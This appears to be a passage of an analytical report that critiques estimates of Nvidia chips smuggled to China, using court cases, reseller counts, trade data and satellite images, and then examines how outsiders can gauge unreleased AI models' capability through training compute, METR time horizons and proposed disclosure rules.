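Epoch's median from the cases is only 530,000, mainly because it discounts the two largest, which make up almost 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, and Epoch's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation in the United States. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China.

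| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | Range in Epoch's model | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 141,000 | 50–100% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 0–100% | 55,000 |
| All others, taken in full | 30,000 | – | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Using 191,000 in the calculation gives about 610,000. A result of 530,000 requires about 165,000, so the model's distributions are probably weighted towards the low end of those ranges, or it also discounts some of the smaller cases.

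In at least one case, Epoch was careful to count only the chips believed to have arrived. The Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. At $25,000 each, roughly the price in Epoch's other H100 cases, that would be 6,400 chips, but Epoch counts only 1,776.

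The detection rate is the weakest number. Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion, where investigators catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because a chip smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Two networks account for nearly all the alleged volume, so the main uncertainty is whether other networks of that size remain undetected, which can't be estimated from tax statistics.

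Epoch also gives two different ranges for the rate. In the main text it is 10–80% with a median of 25%, and in a footnote it is 10–60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's figures fit together, since a lognormal distribution (one that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale) with that range has a median of √(10 × 60) = 24.5%. The choice matters only for the low totals:

| Detection rate | Total, if Epoch accepts 165,000 and reports are 80% accurate |
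|---|---|
| 10% | 1,320,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

Epoch's case-based estimate has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This implies about a one in five chance that the true total is below 300,000, so the estimate doesn't support Epoch's claim that a total above 300,000 is "almost certain".

### The resellers

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100. One told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

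Epoch's second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each one sells, a method it took from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale gives:

75 dealers × 1,565 chips ≈ 118,000 chips

Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers like these, which raises the figure to about 144,000. The top of the range for each dealer is 59 times the bottom, so a few big sellers can determine the total. The uncertainty about the whole market depends on whether dealers' sales rise and fall together. Treating each dealer as independent makes the market's range too narrow, because the highs and lows mostly cancel, while applying one guess about the average dealer to all of them makes it too wide. Epoch's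 model is a compromise between the two.

The two newspapers could have compared the Journal's list of 70 dealers with the Times's list of 100 and used the overlap to estimate how many dealers neither had found.

Prices also give some indication of supply. One broker described an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each, about twice what an H100 cost outside China. By the end of 2025 the premium had shrunk. Newsmax's *Nvidia Sounds Out TSMC for 2M China H200 Chip Orders* (2025), a Reuters story, put the grey-market price of an eight-chip H200 server at over 1.75 million yuan, against the 1.5 million Nvidia expected to charge for a legal one. The smaller premium suggests smuggled chips had become less scarce, although buyers may also have been unwilling to pay more because legal H200s seemed likely to arrive soon.

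For 2024 and 2025 together, the reseller method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Does averaging make the range too narrow?

Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the cases. The top of the interval is nine or ten times the bottom in both original estimates, but only 5.5 times the bottom in the combined one.

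Averaging narrows the range this much only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Epoch doesn't state the exact weights. With 60% on the cases, lognormal distributions and independent errors, the average has a median of about 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly what Epoch published. The table shows what happens under other assumptions:

| How the two estimates are combined | Median | 90% interval | Top / bottom |
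|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's published average | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 5.5 |
| Average, errors half correlated | 630,000 | 230,000–1.7 million | 7.3 |
| Average, errors fully correlated | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million | 9.4 |
| One of the two is right, 60:40 in favour of the cases | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million | 9.7 |

The errors in the two estimates are probably somewhat correlated. Five small cases appear in both sets of evidence. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, and Epoch can't tell how many of those were in the servers covered by the Supermicro indictment. Both methods also require a guess about how many of the chips were new Blackwell models, each of which counts as more than two H100s. But the reseller estimate doesn't use the detection rate, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the case-based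 estimate, so the errors are far from perfectly correlated.

An interval of roughly 230,000 to 1.7 million seems fairer than the published one. The published interval isn't badly wrong, but its lower end is too high, which makes a total below 300,000 look so unlikely. Averaging also raises the median, because both distributions have long upper tails. Even if the two estimates were fully independent, pooling them the standard way, by multiplying their probabilities, would give a median of about 600,000.

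### Earlier estimates

CNAS had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk then used that as a starting point to project smuggling in 2025. Epoch tabulated both beside its own figures:

| | CNAS, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | The two combined | Epoch, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 | 466,000 |
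| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The combined medians are higher than the sums of the yearly ones because the yearly distributions are skewed upwards.

Epoch's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents. A little under half of the gap in H100-equivalents therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

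The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch took much of its reseller model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical reseller sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### A new allegation

In November 2026 the technology news site The Information alleged that a network including Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters couldn't verify this, and Nvidia has dismissed claims of smuggling as far-fetched. If the allegation is true, one network moved nearly five times as many chips as Epoch had counted for Megaspeed.

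The increase is smaller in H100-equivalents, because the chips were reportedly mostly H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch assumed 80% of the missing ones were Blackwells. Replacing Epoch's 111,000 with 240,000 raises the total for all the cases from 282,000 to about 410,000.

Some of the 240,000 chips may never have left Southeast Asia. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that the $7.5 billion includes $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed. That is the value of all Megaspeed's known imports, including the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Unless Megaspeed moved those 86,000 later, they don't belong in the total, which would fall to about 154,000.

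Applying the old formula to the new total would also be a mistake. A detection rate of 25% turns 410,000 into 1.3 million, but Epoch's 25% was a guess about how much smuggling had come to light by April 2026. If the allegation is true, investigators have since found some of the chips that the formula was meant to allow for, so the detection rate has risen. The new evidence supports a higher estimate than before, particularly if it is surprising that a single network was so large, but the estimate should not rise in proportion to the known cases.

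Reuters examined Megaspeed's internal records and found about $13.3 billion in contracts and other deals involving Nvidia technology. According to Exame's *Unidade da Alibaba aparece em acordos de US$ 13,3 bi* (2026), the 110 approvals behind that total included loans, customer deposits and amendments to earlier deals, and some of them overlapped. The total therefore doesn't measure how many chips were involved, and the records don't show that any chips reached China.

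At the other extreme, the American non-profit C4ADS (2026) counted only chips explicitly mentioned in government documents and trade data. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* gives the group's results, including 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese institutions bought over six months and $13.4 million worth routed through other Asian countries between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS said its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

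### Chinese imports and Malaysian exports

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. In September 2026, Epoch compared these records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would explain this. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs, because exporting the chips breaks the rules, but has less reason to lie in China, which doesn't enforce American export controls. In October 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers full of AI chips that had been falsely declared as electronic components.

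If the whole $3.2 billion gap consists of AI servers, it represents about 140,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, at the $15,000 to $23,000 each in Epoch's larger cases. That is a fifth to a third of Epoch's 660,000, through one country alone. Adding it to the cases would probably count some servers twice.

Trade records also differ for reasons other than concealment. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where the ship or plane is going. China can therefore record a server assembled in Malaysia and sent through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. CFR's *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* describes how trade through Hong Kong has traditionally made American figures for imports from China higher than China's figures for exports to America.

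Customs data can also miss chips that nobody is hiding. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that domestic production and recorded imports account for only about half of the chips the United States uses.

A surge in one country's imports is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Many people suspected that the chips were going on to China, but Malaysia has also been building data centres. Epoch AI puts the capacity of one of them, DayOne Nusajaya, at 473 megawatts, enough to run about 325,000 H100s. At Megaspeed's average price of $34,000 per chip, Malaysia would have imported about 190,000 chips, all of which could eventually fit in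 that one data centre. The data are also coarse, because the customs code for computer systems doesn't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

Seizures reveal even less about the total. Malaysian customs linked one syndicate to seizures worth just over $25 million in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1% of the trade gap, though the seizures the article dates took place in 2026 and the gap covers the previous two years. Stopping a shipment at the airport is much harder than finding out about it afterwards, so the share of shipments seized is a poor estimate of the share detected.

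### Looking for data centres

Chips need electricity and cooling, and a large data centre is hard to mistake for anything else. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the best studied in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows its construction in satellite images:

| Date | What the images showed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers clearing the land | 0 |
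| June 2025 | Building 1 finished, some cooling fans turning | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Cooling towers on Building 4, but no vapour and a crane overhead | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning on Building 4, cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning on Building 5 | 81,000 |

Epoch counted a building only after seeing signs that it was in use. At 81,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is growing so quickly that a count in May would have been half the August count.

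Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, but not chips. Epoch estimates that Horinger can supply its computers with 170 megawatts, but how much computing that supports depends on which chips are installed. With the Huawei chips that Epoch thinks are there, the site would have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The same 170 megawatts could run 117,000 actual H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 206,000 H100s. If the buildings secretly held smuggled GB200s, the images would show the same fans and the estimate would be 61% too low.

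Small sites are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found all the sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the result has a physical explanation. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. There are probably 10,000 to 30,000 data centres in the world above a tenth of a megawatt.

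Much of the smuggled stock may be in places like these. Running 660,000 H100-equivalents would take between 550 and 960 megawatts, depending on the mix of chips, about as much as one of the largest American data centres uses. But an order of 300 chips needs less than half a megawatt.

Lists of known sites therefore give lower limits, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) label their figures for Chinese AI clusters that way. But a country's share calculated from such a list can be too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share of the computing power in its dataset at 15%, while Epoch estimates from customs data that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. The dataset also misses sites in other countries, so it can overstate China's share even if many Chinese sites are missing.

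A single document can prove that restricted chips are present without showing how many. In November 2026 a Shanghai company pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a loan, and its filing included the serial number. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and matched it to a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, according to its report carried by The Straits Times. Local media had described the data centre housing the rack as designed for up to 800,000 servers. The rack shows that Blackwells had reached the site, but it could be the only one there or one of thousands.

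### Fifty thousand chips at DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and people began arguing about how many chips it had. DeepSeek had written that it trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't talk about them because of US export controls.

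Both numbers could have been true, because the 2,048 chips were those used in one training run that lasted under two months, while Wang was talking about all the chips the company had.

Wang's figure was probably still too high. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis soon published an estimate of about 50,000 chips from the same Nvidia generation, but only 10,000 of them were H100s. Another 10,000 were H800s and 30,000 were H20s. An H800 computes as fast as an H100, so in H100-equivalents the total was:

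10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500

If SemiAnalysis was right, Wang's claim had an error ratio of about 2. Much of the supposedly illegal stockpile would also have been legal, since Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the rules in force when it launched them.

There is no ground truth to settle the argument. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had developed a new model using thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which a speaker identified as Liang discusses the company's computing infrastructure.

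Orders are also easy to mistake for a stockpile. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so deliveries on that scale would have roughly doubled China's AI computing power. But Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, and China's government hadn't approved any shipments.

National totals in "exaflops", or billions of billions of calculations per second, can be misread by a factor of about 30 if the reader ignores the type of calculation. China aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). That target is measured in 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about 30 times more slowly than 8-bit. Dividing 300 exaflops by the chip's 8-bit speed gives about 150,000 H100s, while dividing it by the ordinary 32-bit speed gives about 4.5 million. The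 Horinger site alone has 160 exaflops at 8 bits, which a careless comparison would count as more than half of the national target.

### A figure for planning

The estimate of 660,000 is a median, and some officials will want a margin of safety. If understating the number is three times as harmful as overstating it, the right planning figure is the 75th percentile. In Epoch's distribution, that is 1.42 times the median, or about 940,000 H100-equivalents.

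| Cost of understating : overstating | Epoch's published distribution | If one of the two estimates is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 660,000 | 590,000 |
| 3 : 1 | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| 9 : 1 | 1.3 million | 1.4 million |
| 19 : 1 | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |

The doubts about Epoch's averaging make no difference at three to one, because the wider distribution also has a lower median. They matter more to someone mainly worried about the extremes.

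An official judging how large a model Chinese companies could train might well consider an understatement three times as harmful as an overstatement. For an official considering a ban on all chip sales to Malaysia, overstating could be the worse mistake, because the ban would hurt many honest buyers. If an overstatement is three times as harmful as an understatement, the planning figure falls to about 465,000.

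## Undisclosed AI capability

Outsiders who know how many chips a company has still don't know what its best AI model can do. Companies usually test and use a new model themselves before they sell it, and they never release some models at all. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published scores for three unreleased models on its own capability index. The best scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

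### Where the comparison with stockpiles breaks

Undisclosed AI capability resembles a hidden stockpile in some ways. The owner knows far more about it than anyone else, outsiders see only what the owner has released, and their evidence becomes outdated as the quantity grows.

But capability has no natural unit. Anthropic's index, AECI, is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges dozens of tests into one number. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so dividing 179.4 by 186.3 to get 0.96 doesn't give an error ratio. Adding 1,000 to every score would change the result to 0.99 without changing any model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has the equal steps that degrees Celsius have. If so, nobody can tell whether a rise from 170 to 180 is as big an improvement as one from 130 to 140.

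A trained model is a set of files, so a thief can copy its full capability while the owner keeps the original. Chips limit how many copies can run at once, and therefore how much work they can do, but they limit the difficulty of that work much less.

The biggest difference is that AI capability has no material balance. A warhead needs about as much plutonium this year as last year, but the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Hui Zhang could reject the figure of 3,000 Chinese warheads because China had only about a sixth of the plutonium needed to make them. If the plutonium needed for each warhead had been falling sixfold a year, China's supply would have been enough for about 3,000 warheads a year later.

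### Guessing from the training run

Outsiders often judge a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of this number for Claude models had typically been too high. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent gains.

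Outsiders who overlook better algorithms can overestimate the computation used to train a model or underestimate the model's capability. Suppose efficiency has risen sixfold in a year and a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who sees how capable the model is, but assumes last year's efficiency, will guess that it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is six times too high. Another who knows the true number of operations but makes the same assumption will expect a much weaker model.

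One outside guess can be examined in detail. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov explained that he had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses for each piece of text, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Nesov had assumed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens for each. After the disclosure he lowered these to roughly 450 billion and 60:

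before: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10²⁶

after: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 0.73 × 10²⁶

The first guess is 4.2 times the second, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. An error in the model's size affects the estimate twice, because a bigger model is also trained on more text. Nesov adjusted the second guess to fit the disclosure, so it isn't ground truth. He also pointed out that Kaplan's "most" allows for the possibility that the larger Fable and Mythos models used more than 10²⁶.

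Estimates based on past trends are no more reliable. Each major GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ operations. But according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less computing than its predecessor for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

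Companies measure how well pretraining has gone by the "loss", which is lower when the model predicts better. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures and proposed using them to set common safety limits. Kaplan replied that the loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

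| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but it scored 12 points below o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

### Why test results are often too low

The best-known direct measure of capability is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate against task length.

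A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually work several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length, and the chance on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt and another third on none.

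In November 2026 METR published results on a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

Results like these are often lower limits, partly because testers have limited time and money. METR has to give each model tools and a program to run it, and it caps how much text the model can produce. A better setup might turn some failures into successes. For the AECI chart, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as they are available to the public. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, and some of the three-point gap between it and Fable 5.2 may reflect this difference in setup.

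Tests also run out of hard questions. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a far better model could hardly score above 93%. METR has had the same problem, even after enlarging its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

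### When test results are too high

A good score can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can grade them. Companies can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at them. Ordinary work is messier, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic grading.

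Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. One of the method's developers, writing for METR (2026), reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing a screen and operating a computer. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only one to three minutes on those tasks. In the November study, METR asked models to design new tests for AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

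Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these trends with records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. He finds that the tasks models complete there are much shorter than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. His evidence is a useful correction to the charts, but it may understate what models can do, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may keep long ones for themselves out of habit.

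The human times are uncertain as well. METR's contractors don't know the project, and people familiar with it would be faster, so the horizons may be too long. On the other hand, METR leaves out attempts in which the contractor failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for these would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis, so the growth rate is much better established than the horizons themselves.

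The ranges for single models are very wide. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same tasks.

### The unreleased lead

A time horizon is measured in hours and has a real zero, so an error ratio makes sense for it. The delay formula for a growing stockpile then applies, with the age of the evidence replaced by the lead of the best internal model over the best public one. At a doubling time of 3.6 months:

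| Lead | Internal horizon / public horizon | r | If the public horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 0.68 | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.0 | 0.50 | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 0.46 | 58 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 0.31 | 86 hours |

The six-month figure is an assumption, and the last column also depends on the trend continuing beyond the tasks METR has been able to test.

A few real leads are documented. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for about four months, from February to June 2026. However, outsiders knew of the model for part of that time because Anthropic announced a preview in April.

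The AECI figures published in December allow a more direct comparison:

| 2026 | Best unreleased Claude model | Best released Claude model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 |

The August gap is too small to mean much, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual models on its index extend about one to four points either way. By November the gap was considerably larger. The September model was still ahead of every released Claude model in early December, so Anthropic was at least two months ahead of its own products.

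Anthropic's best public score rose from 169.9 to 179.4 between June and November, or 1.9 points a month, so the 6.9-point gap in November equals about 3.6 months of progress. Epoch AI found that the best public score on its index had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the gap would equal almost six months. The first rate is the better match for the doubling time because both are recent, and it implies that Anthropic's best internal model had perhaps twice the time horizon of its best public one. This is a rough inference, because index points and time horizons don't have to rise together.

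The lead grew from August to November, as the best internal score rose 10.5 points and the best public score rose 4.8. Outsiders would therefore have underestimated the growth of capability as well as its level. If the lead had stayed constant, they would have got the growth right and underestimated only the level, like the analysts who knew of ten depots out of 25. Three months is a short period, and scores jump when new models arrive, so the lead may shrink again with the next release.

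OpenAI also has an unreleased model. In November, the company disclosed that the model's loss on its own code was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published no capability score for the unreleased model, so its lead over Astra can't be converted into months.

### Outside testers and disclosure rules

The most useful evidence would come from outsiders who can test models before release. From August to October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining data on training and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

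Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 largely because it had data on newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that progress hadn't otherwise sped up.

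Even with access, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public has to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.

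Disclosure rules could cover every large developer, but existing ones rely on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 didn't reach. Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so similar models would soon fall below the lower threshold too.

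A rule based on test scores would stay useful for longer. Kaplan also argues that scores are harder to manipulate than loss. A company could make its loss look worse with little effect on sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a finished model score worse, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. The rule could require companies to report when each internal model finished training, how it scored on a test run by outsiders, how much effort went into the test, and when the model was released. Anyone could then use these reports to calculate the lead.

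The dates need checking as much as the scores. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. But it gives some weight to an earlier mention of the delay in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, because a false statement there carries legal risk.

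### Forecasts that can already be checked

Outsiders' guesses have rarely been set beside later evidence, but three comparisons are possible:

| Quantity | Outside figure | Later evidence | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the Opus 4 models | 3 × 10²⁶ | Probably under 10²⁶ | Over 3 |
| Speed-up of AI progress due to AI, 2026 | 1.15–1.3 times | About 1.8 times | 0.64–0.72 |
| Growth in time horizons over nine months of 2025 | 2.4 times | About 6 times | 0.41 |

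The first row is Nesov's guess. The second is a forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Mowshowitz quotes. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so a doubling of the pace implies that AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR's figures are so uncertain that the top of Greenblatt's range may have been right.

The third row extrapolates from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That rate implies growth of 2.4 times in nine months. The paper also mentioned that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, so a careful reader would have expected faster growth.

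The errors in the table are consistent with each other, since people who underestimated how fast algorithms were improving would have guessed too much computing and too little progress. But these three cases happened to be easy to find, and someone looking for exaggerated forecasts of AI progress could probably find just as many.

People inside a company can also be badly wrong. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying, in one of its risk reports, on a small staff survey.

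METR's researchers extrapolated the original trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Public models would get there around September 2027 if their horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026. An internal model with a lead of 3.6 months would get there in May 2027.
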